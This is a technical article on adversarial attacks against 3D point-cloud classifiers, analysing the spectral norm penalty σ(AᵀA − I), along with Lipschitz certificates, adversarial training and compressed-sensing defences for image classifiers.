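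These attacks apply the same 3×3 matrix A to every point in the cloud, so the attacker chooses nine numbers instead of the 6,144 needed to move 2,048 points separately.

### From a restricted constant to σ(AᵀA − I)

The measure comes from Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, who wanted to recover signals from corrupted data. They needed matrices that nearly preserve the length of sparse vectors, meaning vectors with few nonzero entries. The restricted isometry constant of order s is the smallest number c for which

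(1 − c)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + c)‖x‖²

holds for every vector x with at most s nonzero entries. A matrix has the restricted isometry property of order s, for a given constant, if it satisfies this inequality.

The restricted isometry constant depends on the order. For example, the matrix with columns (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1) has a constant of zero at order 1, because all three columns have length 1. But the first two columns are not perpendicular, so the matrix multiplies the squared length of (1, 1, 0) by 1.6 and that of (1, −1, 0) by 0.4. The constant of order 2 is therefore 0.6.

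This constant is hard to compute for large matrices because the obvious method checks every set of s columns. With 1,000 columns and s = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets. *Compressed Sensing* (2010) describes the constant as the largest distance from 1 among the eigenvalues of all the submatrices corresponding to these sets. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property*, proved that computing the constant is NP-hard, so no efficient method works for every matrix unless P = NP. Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues (2012), in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard*, proved that even testing whether a matrix has the property for a given constant is NP-hard.

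Zhao and colleagues avoid the search over sets of columns by allowing all vectors, so they only need to check the full set. The search would have been trivial anyway for a 3 × 3 matrix, because three columns form only seven nonempty sets. The word "restricted" no longer applies, because the constant now measures how far A is from being an ordinary isometry.

The formula takes a few lines to derive. The squared length of Ax is xᵀAᵀAx, and the squared length of x is xᵀx. The relative change in squared length is therefore

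‖Ax‖²/‖x‖² − 1 = xᵀ(AᵀA − I)x / xᵀx.

The matrix AᵀA − I is symmetric, so it has three perpendicular eigenvectors of length 1, with eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃. If x has components a₁, a₂ and a₃ along them, the right-hand side becomes

(μ₁a₁² + μ₂a₂² + μ₃a₃²) / (a₁² + a₂² + a₃²).

This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so its absolute value can't exceed the largest |μ|. It reaches that bound when x points along the matching eigenvector. The smallest valid c is therefore the largest |μ|. Because AᵀA − I is symmetric, the largest |μ| is also the matrix's largest singular value, so c = σ(AᵀA − I). Zhao and colleagues call this quantity the spectral norm penalty.

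Because A is linear, the same bound applies to the distance between any two points of the shape. With a penalty of c, each distance stays between √(1 − c) and √(1 + c) times its original value. If the singular values of A are s₁, s₂ and s₃, the penalty is the largest of |s₁² − 1|, |s₂² − 1| and |s₃² − 1|.

The penalty depends only on the direction in which the shape is distorted most. Stretching a chair by 10% in height gives a penalty of 1.1² − 1 = 0.21, and so does enlarging the whole chair by 10%, even though its shape doesn't change. The penalty is also uneven between growth and shrinkage, since flattening an object completely gives a penalty of 1, the same as making it 41% taller.

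### Rotations chosen by Thompson sampling

The first attack is a black-box attack that uses only isometries, so its penalty is always zero. Zhao and colleagues let each of the three rotation angles run from −180° to 180° and cut each range into four, which gives 64 boxes of possible rotations. Some boxes are more likely than others to contain a rotation that fools the model, and the attack learns which ones through Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between options with unknown success rates:

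1. Give each box a probability distribution over its success rate, with all rates equally likely at the start.
2. Draw one possible rate from each box's distribution and choose the box with the highest draw.
3. Pick three angles at random inside that box, rotate the cloud and query the model.
4. Record a success if the label is wrong and a failure if it is right, and update the box's distribution.

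A box with three successes and one failure has an estimated success rate of 4/6, or about 67%, because the starting distribution counts as one success and one failure. The counts carry over from one object to the next, so the attack gets better at choosing boxes. Boxes that have rarely been tried have wide distributions and sometimes produce the highest draw, which keeps the search from settling on particular boxes too early.

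Zhao and colleagues attacked PointNet, PointNet++, DG-CNN and RS-CNN, four networks that take point clouds directly as input. They trained the networks on ModelNet40, which has 9,843 training and 2,468 test clouds of computer-drawn objects in 40 categories, and on a 16-category part of ShapeNet. They attacked 2,000 clouds at a time and counted only those the network had classified correctly.

On ModelNet40, a single rotation fooled the networks 80% to 93% of the time, and ten attempts raised this to 96% to 98%. On the ShapeNet clouds, ten attempts succeeded 93% to 98% of the time. The tables do not include rotations drawn uniformly at random, so they don't show how much Thompson sampling helped. The high success rate of the first attempt suggests that almost any large rotation would fool the networks.

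The training explains much of the networks' vulnerability to rotation. Zhao and colleagues had randomly rotated the training clouds only about the vertical axis, so the training data included no tilted or upside-down chairs. When they trained PointNet on clouds rotated about all three axes, its mean accuracy fell to 69.5%. Rotating only 10% to 30% of the training clouds this way kept accuracy near 90%, but rotation attacks still succeeded about 80% of the time.

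Rotation is a less serious weakness now. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui, 2026) compared ten network designs, some with rotation invariance built in, by measuring how much a network's internal summary of an object drifts as the rotation grows from 80° to 120°. On a ten-category subset of ModelNet40, turning objects about the vertical axis gave a drift of 0.259 for PointNet and 0.169 for DGCNN, but statistically zero for RIConv, which uses features that don't depend on orientation. However, RIConv and its relatives were among the designs most sensitive to random noise in four of five datasets. Training ordinary networks on a wider range of angles also made them nearly as robust to rotation as the invariant ones.

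These designs would make the penalty more informative. An attacker can nearly always fool PointNet by rotating the shape, which adds no penalty. A perfectly rotation-invariant network gives the same answer for every rotation, so the attacker would have to distort the shape, and the penalty would measure how much.

### Gradient steps on the matrix

The second attack is a white-box attack that begins with up to 50 rotations chosen by Thompson sampling. If one of them fools the model, the attack stops there. Otherwise it starts from the rotation that left the model least confident in the true label, and adjusts all nine entries of A to reduce

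σ(AᵀA − I) + λ·g(PAᵀ).

Here PAᵀ is the transformed cloud, and g measures how far the score of a chosen wrong label falls short of the highest competing score. Zhao and colleagues chose the label the model ranked second. Each step changes A slightly to reduce the sum, and the attack stops when the model mislabels the cloud or the steps run out.

Unlike PGD, the procedure does not cap the size of the change. It balances distortion against misclassification, with λ = 0.001 setting their relative weight. The penalties therefore measure the distortion the attack used, not a budget set in advance.

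The table shows the results on ModelNet40. The success rates are percentages, and both gradient columns include the successes from rotation alone.

| Network | One rotation | Up to 50 gradient steps | Highest penalty | Up to 1,000 gradient steps | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 92.69 | 99.66 | 0.064 | 100.00 | 1.11 |
| PointNet++ | 83.74 | 98.11 | 0.055 | 98.88 | 1.00 |
| DG-CNN | 79.57 | 98.28 | 0.066 | 99.45 | 0.99 |
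| RS-CNN | 85.68 | 98.38 | 0.068 | 99.33 | 0.84 |

The attacks succeeded at least 98.11% of the time with penalties of at most 0.068, but nearly all the successes came from rotation alone, which has a penalty of exactly zero. The high success rate is therefore not strong evidence that tiny distortions fool these networks. For PointNet, the mean penalty after 50 steps was 0.00008 over all successes and 0.033 over those with a nonzero penalty. The ratio of these means implies that only about 0.2% of the successful attacks distorted the shape at all. For PointNet++ the share was about 1.7%, the highest of the four networks.

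The overall mean therefore mostly reflects how often a rotation was enough. The mean over nonzero penalties covers only the cases where the attacker had to distort the shape, so it better indicates what the distorted shapes look like. For PointNet, this mean was 0.331 after 1,000 steps, ten times its value after 50 steps. The extra steps raised the success rates by about one percentage point or less, and the hardest objects evidently required a lot of stretching.

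The next table converts penalties from the paper into the largest possible changes in length.

| Penalty | Source of the figure | Largest stretch | Largest shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.068 | Highest after 50 steps | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| 0.2033 | Staircase classified as a person | 9.7% | 10.7% |
| 0.356 | Mean of nonzero penalties, starting angles within ±2.81° | 16% | 20% |
| 1.11 | Highest after 1,000 steps | 45% | no limit |
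| 2.605 | Highest, starting angles within ±2.81° | 90% | no limit |

A penalty above 1 means that the object was stretched in some direction, because a squared length can't fall by more than 100%. With a penalty of 2.605, the object grew to 1.9 times its original length in at least one direction, and it could have shrunk by any amount in the others. A penalty below 1 could come from either stretching or shrinking in the most distorted direction.

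In the paper's illustration, PointNet recognized the original staircase with 99.91% confidence and labelled the altered version a person with 72.66% confidence. Zhao and colleagues say the attack preserved the global shape well, which is plausible for a change in length of about 10%.

They also found that adversarial clouds made for one network fooled another 81% to 96% of the time, and took this as a sign that the attack exploits the global geometry of the shapes. Most of this transfer is probably due to rotation. Clouds made for PointNet fooled RS-CNN 85.4% of the time, slightly less often than the single rotation in the first table did. The largest advantage over a single rotation was just under ten percentage points, for clouds made for DG-CNN and tested on PointNet++.

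### Is a rotation of ±2.81° imperceptible?

The paper's abstract reports a success rate above 95% "within an imperceptible rotation range" of ±2.81°. The experiment behind this claim attacked PointNet on ModelNet40 with ever smaller starting rotations, allowing up to 100 rotations and then up to 1,000 gradient steps.

| Limit on each starting angle | Success, rotation alone (%) | Success, with gradient steps (%) | Mean nonzero penalty | Highest penalty |
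|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±90° | 99.3 | 100.0 | 0.201 | 1.012 |
| ±45° | 99.4 | 99.9 | 0.197 | 0.443 |
| ±22.5° | 98.2 | 99.9 | 0.214 | 1.460 |
| ±11.25° | 69.5 | 99.8 | 0.139 | 1.406 |
| ±5.63° | 18.0 | 98.2 | 0.246 | 1.833 |
| ±2.81° | 5.5 | 95.5 | 0.356 | 2.605 |

Within ±2.81°, rotation alone almost always failed, so the claim pairs this small angle with a success rate that depended mostly on gradient steps that could distort the shape. Those steps added the other 90 percentage points, and the distortion was larger than in any other row. Zhao and colleagues mention that the mean penalties stay below 0.3, but the relevant mean, 0.287, includes the attacks that used no distortion. The mean over the rest is 0.356, which allows a stretch of 16%, and the standard deviation of 0.28 means that many of the changes were larger.

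The final angle could also be larger than 2.81°. The limit applies separately to each of the three starting angles, so the combined starting rotation can reach about 4.9°. After that, the gradient steps can turn the object further at almost no cost. Any invertible matrix A can be written as QS, where S stretches space along perpendicular directions and Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Then

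AᵀA = SᵀQᵀQS = S²,

and Q disappears from the penalty. Suppose A starts as the identity matrix and the attack changes two opposite off-diagonal entries from 0 to 0.1 and −0.1. This turns the object by 5.7° and costs only 0.01, while changing one diagonal entry from 1 to 1.1 stretches the object and costs 0.21. An attack that minimizes the penalty has every reason to use the cheap turn. Zhao and colleagues could have recovered Q from each final matrix and reported its angle, but the main text of the paper gives no final angles. It doesn't report a test with human viewers either.

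A transformation with zero penalty can still be visible, because the penalty depends only on A, while whether people see a rotation depends on the object. A half-turn about a horizontal axis has zero penalty, but it leaves an airplane upside down, which anyone would notice. A half-turn of a round vase about its own axis also has zero penalty, and nobody could see it. Chowdhury and colleagues left bottles, vases and cones out of their tests because turning them about the vertical axis changes almost nothing.

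Some human evidence comes from research on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker alters training examples so that a hidden trigger later produces a chosen label. *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (2025) describes a study in which 20 people saw pictures of ten objects, each in its original form and in five altered versions, one per attack. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely each version was to have been modified. The table also gives the Chamfer distance, which is the average distance from each point of one cloud to the nearest point of the other. These distances are averages over four networks on ModelNet40, multiplied by 1,000.

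| Change to the cloud | Mean human rating | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|
| Small added ball of points | 4.79 | 4.08 |
| Local deformations (IRBA) | 4.05 | 18.54 |
| Rotation by 10° | 3.33 | 5.31 |
| Spectral change to the whole cloud (IBAPC) | 2.76 | 1.52 |
| Spectral change to selected patches (SPBA) | 1.53 | 1.08 |

The rotation has a spectral norm penalty of zero, yet people found it more suspicious than the patch attack, which moved 44% of the points. The penalty is undefined for the other four changes, because no single matrix A can produce them. The study adapted its procedure from *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022). That paper's attack, IRBA, received the second-highest suspicion rating, although the title describes it as imperceptible.

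This is direct evidence that an isometry can be visible, but it doesn't settle whether people would notice a turn of 2.81°. The rotation tested was more than three times as large, the participants all studied computer science, and they saw the original next to the altered versions. The paper also gives no rating for unaltered clouds, so it is unclear how far a score of 1.53 is from the score of an unchanged object.

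Zhao and colleagues justified going beyond exact isometries by saying that people easily recognize a stretched object. This is a better argument that the object keeps its label than that the change is imperceptible. A small penalty is reasonable evidence that the label still applies, because a slightly stretched and rotated staircase is still a staircase. The argument is weaker when an object is stretched to 1.9 times its original length. ModelNet40 has separate categories for nightstands and dressers, and a nightstand stretched that far in one direction could reasonably count as a dresser.

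### What later attacks measure instead

Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, also used isometry but applied it to the object's surface, asking whether curves drawn on it keep their lengths. They call this essentially different from the approach of Zhao and colleagues. For example, rolling a sheet of paper into a tube preserves the length of every curve on the paper but reduces the straight-line distance between two opposite edges to zero.

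Curve lengths are hard to control directly, so the attack penalizes changes in Gaussian curvature, which measures how a surface bends at each point. Miao and colleagues state a theorem that small changes in curvature make two surfaces nearly isometric. The guarantee is weak because their definition multiplies the permitted change in length by an unspecified constant. For example, a flat sheet stretched to twice its length still has zero curvature everywhere. The attack had a 98.45% success rate against PointNet when aiming for a particular wrong label. When Miao and colleagues 3D-printed 50 of the objects and scanned them, 80% of the scans still fooled the network. Preserving lengths on the surface doesn't guarantee imperceptibility either, since rolling up a flat sheet preserves them but visibly changes its shape.

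Recent attacks have mostly returned to measuring point positions. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) tests its attack under two ℓ∞ budgets, and *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025) reports three measures of geometric distortion. *Topo-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues, 2026) limits how far each point may move. Its attack changes features such as loops and cavities, and its loss adds terms for Chamfer distance, surface direction, curvature and smoothness. None of these attacks uses σ(AᵀA − I), and most couldn't because they move points individually.

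Chamfer distance handles the earlier examples better than the spectral norm penalty. It is large for an upside-down airplane and close to zero for a vase turned about its own axis, since each point of the vase lands near where another point was. But it averages over the whole cloud, so it can stay small even when a local change is conspicuous. In the rating study, the added ball had a smaller Chamfer distance than the 10° rotation, but people found it by far the most obvious alteration.

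Other work focuses on keeping points near the surface. *PWAVEP* (2026) reports that the earliest attacks, adapted from attacks on images, often left points visibly detached from the object. Tang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field*, attribute poor imperceptibility to points leaving the surface, and pull them back towards it. HiT-ADV, another attack that *PWAVEP* describes, hides its deformations where the surface is already complex. A measure computed from A alone can't take the surface into account, because A contains no information about the object.

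*Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces CageAttack, the method most similar to the linear attack. It surrounds the object with a coarse cage and moves the cage's corners, and each point inside moves with them because its position is a weighted average of theirs. If the same matrix A moves all the corners, it also moves every point, so the linear attack is a special case. CageAttack can also bend one part of an object without changing another. Tang, Du and colleagues argue that strict limits on displacement make attacks less effective against other networks and against defences, and that a deformation need only look natural. For example, a viewer who has never seen the original chair has no reason to suspect that its back was lengthened.

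## What can matrix norms guarantee about a model's response?

A perturbation budget limits how much a model's input changes, but whether the label changes depends on the output. Matrix norms limit how much a network can magnify a perturbation, and some of these limits can be used to prove that no perturbation within a given norm bound changes the label.

### The Jacobian and its worst direction

A classifier computes a list of scores f(x), one per class, and returns the class with the highest score. For small perturbations the scores change almost linearly:

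f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ Jδ.

Here J is the Jacobian, whose rows are the gradients of the class scores. The operator norm of J from ℓp to ℓq is

‖J‖p→q = the largest value of ‖Jv‖q over all v with ‖v‖p = 1.

Any perturbation δ is a vector v of length 1 multiplied by ‖δ‖p, so Jδ is Jv multiplied by the same number. It follows that

‖Jδ‖q ≤ ‖J‖p→q ‖δ‖p,

and at least one direction reaches the bound.

Suppose a toy model has two inputs, two classes and a Jacobian J with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). If we use ℓ2 for inputs and outputs, the operator norm is the spectral norm. The matrix JᵀJ has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 45 and 5, so the singular values of J are √45 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24. A perturbation of length 0.1 moves the scores by 0.67 along (1, 1) and by 0.22 along (1, −1).

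*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) lists the rule for each pair of norms. The table shows the results of applying these rules to the toy Jacobian.

| Input norm | Output in ℓ1 | Output in ℓ2 | Output in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 7 (largest ℓ1 norm of a column) | 5 (largest ℓ2 norm of a column) | 5 (largest absolute entry) |
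| ℓ2 | 8.60 (NP-hard in general) | 6.71 (largest singular value) | 6.40 (largest ℓ2 norm of a row) |
| ℓ∞ | 12 (NP-hard in general) | 9.49 (NP-hard in general) | 9 (largest ℓ1 norm of a row) |

With an ℓ∞ budget, at least one worst-case perturbation always moves every input value up or down by the full amount. The toy model has four combinations of up and down moves to check, but a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷².

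The perturbation that moves the scores furthest is not always the best one for changing the label. Suppose the toy model's first class leads by 0.45. The gradient of the second score minus the first is (4, 5) − (3, 0) = (1, 5). A perturbation of length 0.1 along the top singular vector, (1, 1), raises this difference by only 0.42, so the label stays the same. A perturbation of the same length along (1, 5) raises it by 0.51 and changes the label. The top singular vector gives the largest ℓ2 change in the scores for a given ℓ2 budget. An attacker who wants a wrong label does better to move against the gradient of the margin, the top score's lead over the runner-up.

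Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, derived the general rule. In a linear approximation, changing the label takes a perturbation with an ℓp norm of at least

margin / ‖gradient of the margin‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For the toy model this is 0.45/√26 ≈ 0.088 in ℓ2 and 0.45/6 = 0.075 in ℓ∞. Balda and colleagues started from a different requirement, that an "oracle classifier" representing the naked eye should still assign the original label. Since the oracle has no known formula, they replaced this requirement with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε and assumed that an observer wouldn't notice the perturbation if ε was small enough.

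### Where the linear approximation fails

Many networks alternate linear layers with ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network is exactly linear as long as no ReLU switches on or off. A perturbation large enough to switch some ReLUs changes the Jacobian.

For example, a unit that computes max(0, 100(x − 0.05)) has a slope of zero at x = 0. Under the linear approximation, raising x to 0.1 has no effect, but the output actually rises from 0 to 5. So a small Jacobian norm at an image does not rule out adversarial examples nearby.

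Training affects how far from an image the linear approximation holds. In CIFAR-10 networks, Roth and colleagues found that adversarially trained models stayed close to linear up to about the perturbation budget used in training, even in adversarial directions. Normally trained models departed from linearity much more, and their largest singular values grew a short distance from the original image.

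### From layer norms to a certificate

A guarantee needs a bound that also holds away from x. A network has Lipschitz constant L if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. In ℓ2, this makes a label safe against every perturbation with

‖δ‖₂ ≤ margin / (√2·L).

If the leading score changes by a and a rival score changes by b, the rival gains b − a on the leader. This gain is at most √2·√(a² + b²), and therefore at most √2·L‖δ‖₂. In the toy model, the certified radius is 0.45/(√2 × 6.71) ≈ 0.047, about half the true distance of 0.088.

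In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks built for such certificates, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) emphasize that once L is known, calculating a certificate takes only a single run of the network. They also point out that a certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A model that confidently calls a panda a gibbon can have a certificate for that prediction.

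The usual way to bound L is to multiply the norms of the layers. A linear layer with weight matrix W lengthens a difference by at most σ(W), and a ReLU never lengthens it, so

L ≤ σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(W_K).

The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer multiplies two positive inputs by 2 and 0.5, and the next multiplies them by 0.5 and 2. Each layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, but together the layers leave the inputs unchanged. For ten such pairs the bound is 4¹⁰, about a million, while the true constant is still 1. A radius certified with this bound would be about a million times smaller than one certified with the true constant.

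Real networks are less extreme, but the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Roth and colleagues add that even the exact global constant can be misleading, because the scores may change steeply between classes, where few real images lie.

### Spectral normalization and orthogonal layers

Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so every layer has a spectral norm of 1 and the product of the layers' norms is also 1. Programs estimate this singular value with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and then by Wᵀ. For the toy Jacobian, starting from (1, 0) gives a vector proportional to (5, 4) after one round and (41, 40) after two, which is already close to the direction of the top singular vector, (1, 1).

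Rescaling a finished network doesn't change its certified radius, because dividing all the scores by 10 divides both the margin and L by 10. The constraint helps when applied during training, because the network then can't enlarge its margins just by enlarging its weights.

Normalization also shrinks the other singular values. A layer with singular values of 10 and 1 ends up with 1 and 0.1, so some of the signal fades from layer to layer. Orthogonal layers avoid this because all their singular values are 1. They satisfy WᵀW = I, so they preserve distances between points. Parseval networks, an early method, added a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖F² during training. Brau and colleagues note that such a penalty makes the weights only approximately orthogonal, so newer designs build the constraint into the weights or the training steps.

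Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, instead used normalization to narrow the gap between adversarially trained networks' accuracy on training images and on new ones, which is often large. With AlexNet on CIFAR-10, normalization raised test accuracy under attack by 9, 11 and 4 percentage points for three ways of generating the training perturbations. These gains are useful, but they were measured against particular attacks, and stronger attacks could still lower the accuracy.

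Batch normalization is one of two common components that make the product of weight norms an unsafe guide. It divides each feature by its size across a batch of inputs, so a feature of size 0.01 grows a hundredfold. Soleymani and colleagues proved that the Lipschitz constant of a network with batch normalization can grow exponentially with depth even if every weight matrix is orthogonal. Their proof uses two almost identical batches, one of which lacks full rank. The normalization enlarges the difference between them layer after layer.

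This is a worst-case result about specially chosen weights. Also, deployed networks often use averages stored during training, which turn batch normalization into a fixed rescaling whose norm can be calculated.

Transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, are harder to certify because their central component, standard attention, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

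### Adversarial training as a penalty on the operator norm

In adversarial training, developers attack the network as it trains and teach it to handle the perturbed images. Roth and colleagues proved that an idealized version of this is equivalent to penalizing the operator norm of the network's Jacobian at each training image.

Suppose the attacker chooses δ to maximize ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖q within an ℓp budget ε. If the network is exactly linear within the budget, this difference is ‖Jδ‖q, and its maximum is ε‖J‖p→q. Training the network to make this maximum small is therefore the same as training it to make the operator norm of J small. Under the same assumption, PGD with infinitely large steps is a version of the power method, because each step discards the old perturbation and keeps only the newest direction.

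The theorem has four conditions:

- p and q are each 1, 2 or ∞.
- The attacker maximizes the ℓq distance between the original and altered scores.
- No ReLU switches anywhere within the budget.
- The step size tends to infinity.

Standard adversarial training violates the last three conditions. Mądry and colleagues, for example, used a classification loss and steps of 2 within a budget of 8. The evidence for a connection in practice is therefore experimental.

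Roth and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks both ways and tuned the penalties so that accuracy on unmodified images matched. The two methods gave almost the same accuracy under attack over a range of budgets, and both greatly reduced the singular values of the Jacobian. A penalty on the spectral norms of the individual layers barely changed those singular values and added little robustness. This is compatible with the gains Farnia and colleagues reported, because they combined normalization with adversarial training.

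The experiments are good evidence that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive near real images. They don't provide a certificate, because a small Jacobian norm at the training images doesn't bound how much the network's output can change around a new image.

### How large are current certificates?

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) identifies Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the two leading methods for ℓ2 certificates. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the majority label. It works with any classifier but needs many runs of the network, and its guarantee, unlike a Lipschitz certificate, has a small probability of error.

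Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained much larger Lipschitz networks than earlier teams had. In *LipNeXt*, they kept the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training and replaced convolutions with length-preserving shifts of the image features. The table gives certified robust accuracy, the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certificate of at least the stated ℓ2 radius. These figures are lower bounds on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give upper bounds.

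| Dataset | No perturbation | Radius 36/255 | Radius 72/255 | Radius 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

The CIFAR networks had 512 million parameters and trained partly on synthetic images. On the full ImageNet, a network with two billion parameters reached 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. A second version, trained for a radius of 1, reached 22.4%, while the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison reached 14.2%. Larger networks are clearly helping, but training for the larger radius greatly reduced accuracy on unmodified images, to 41.0%.

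The radii are also small. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 0.65 levels, which is less than the smallest change an 8-bit image can store. The largest radius in the table, 108/255, guarantees safety against ℓ∞ perturbations of only about 2 levels, a quarter of the usual budget of 8.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, describes certifiable robustness as consistent predictions within a specified norm ball. That ball does not match the set of changes people would overlook. Raising every value in a CIFAR-10 image by one level is a change with an ℓ2 norm of 55/255, so a certificate of radius 36/255 doesn't cover it, although hardly anyone would notice it. The certificate does cover a change of 36 levels in one colour of a single pixel, which could stand out against a plain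 background.

### Recovering a sparse image from a few bad pixels

Zhao and colleagues adapted restricted isometry, originally a tool for signal recovery, to measure the distortion of 3D shapes. It has also been used in signal recovery to defend image classifiers. Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2019), in *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise*, studied a method that repairs an image before passing it to the classifier.

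A Fourier-type transform writes an image as a sum of waves with one coefficient per wave. In natural images, a small share of the coefficients carries most of the picture. If x̂ is the list of coefficients, F is the matrix that turns them into pixels, and e is the attacker's change, then the defender receives

y = Fx̂ + e.

This is the combined matrix A = [F I] applied to x̂ and e. The system has twice as many unknowns as pixels, so many combinations of x̂ and e fit the image. But if only a few coefficients and a few pixel changes can be nonzero, the two parts can be told apart. A single bright pixel contains waves of every frequency, so a few waves can't reproduce it.

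Dhaliwal and Hambrook proved that A changes the squared length of any such sparse combination by at most a fraction

√(ckt/n).

Here n is the number of pixels in a channel, k is the number of nonzero coefficients and t is the number of altered pixels. The constant c describes how evenly the transform spreads each wave over the picture. Every entry of F has a squared magnitude of at most c/n, and c = 1 for the discrete Fourier transform.

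A short argument gives the same constant. The waves have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the single-pixel patterns. Overlaps therefore occur only between waves and pixel patterns, and they form a k × t block of F. The spectral norm of this block determines the restricted isometry constant, and it is at most the Frobenius norm, which is at most √(kt·c/n).

For a 28 × 28 MNIST digit with n = 784, c = 1, k = 40 and t = 3, the constant is √(120/784) ≈ 0.39, so A keeps the squared length of every such combination between 61% and 139% of its original value.

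This implies that the clean image is unique. Suppose two different combinations, each with at most 40 coefficients and three altered pixels, produced the same y. Their difference would have at most 80 coefficients and six pixels, and A would map it to zero. But the constant for 80 and 6 is √(480/784) ≈ 0.78, so A preserves at least 22% of the squared length of any such difference, which means the difference must be zero.

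It is not enough to guarantee that the proposed algorithms find that image. One of them, iterative hard thresholding, repeatedly updates its estimate and keeps only the k largest coefficients and the t largest pixel changes. It has two guarantees, which require the constant multiplied by √27 and √8, respectively, to be below 1. Neither holds here, because the products are 2.03 and 1.11. The condition for basis pursuit, which looks for the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm, also fails. With three bad pixels, the first thresholding guarantee covers at most nine coefficients and the second at most 32.

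The second guarantee is also weak where it applies. Its error bound includes more than twice the ℓ2 norm of the attacker's change, while the bound for an unrepaired image includes that norm only once. The result for ℓ2 attacks has the same problem. If the attacker's change has a norm of at most η, the guarantee is that the recovered coefficients are within 6η of the originals, but the unrepaired coefficients are already within η.

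The first guarantee is more useful because the final error need not grow with the size of the pixel changes. The guarantee would still hold if the attacker turned three pixels from black to white, which anyone would notice on a plain background, but not if the attacker changed all 784 pixels by one level, which hardly anyone would notice.

In experiments, an attack on one pixel reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 77.4% to zero, and repair restored it to 71.8%. Against a Carlini–Wagner attack that changed 18 pixels on average, repair raised another network's accuracy from 8.7% to 83.0%. Against an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.015, accuracy rose only from 7.4% to 49.4%. Dhaliwal and Hambrook thought it would be hard to design an attack that survives the repair, but they didn't test one. Their experiments used a cosine transform, for which c is about 2 or more. With c = 2, the uniqueness argument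 above also fails, because 0.78 becomes 1.11.

A defender rarely knows which norm an attacker will use. In *Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images* (2021), Gupta, Chattopadhyay and Yadav therefore proposed a program that learns which of four recovery methods suits the attack. Their theorems require a small restricted isometry constant, but they apply this requirement to the full transform, which preserves every length and so has a constant of zero. The requirement is therefore always met and doesn't help separate the attack from the image.

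### A certificate for sparse codes

Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, used restricted isometry to certify the classifier itself. Their model first describes an image as a combination of patterns from a learned dictionary D. It finds the code z that minimizes

½‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁,

where a larger λ makes the model use fewer patterns. A linear classifier then assigns a label from z.

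The certificate guarantees the same label for every perturbation with

‖δ‖₂ ≤ min{τ/2, ρ√(1 − η)/c_W}.

The classifier's margin is ρ, and c_W is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. The restricted isometry constant η applies to combinations of up to s patterns. A pattern can enter the code only when its match with the unexplained part of the image reaches λ, and the encoder gap τ measures how far all but s of the patterns are from that threshold.

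The two terms guard against different failures. If a perturbation is smaller than τ/2, any new patterns it brings in are few enough that the restricted isometry bound still applies. The code then moves by at most ‖δ‖₂/√(1 − η), and the difference between two class scores changes by at most c_W times that amount. For example, if τ = 0.2, ρ = 0.3, η = 0.36 and c_W = 2, the terms are 0.10 and 0.12, and the certified radius is the smaller, 0.10.

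Computing η exactly is generally infeasible, so Sulam and colleagues replaced it with an upper bound based on the overlaps between patterns. This makes the certificate smaller but easy to compute. On 200 MNIST test images, a model with 256 patterns achieved certified accuracy comparable to randomized smoothing without classifying many noisy copies of each image.

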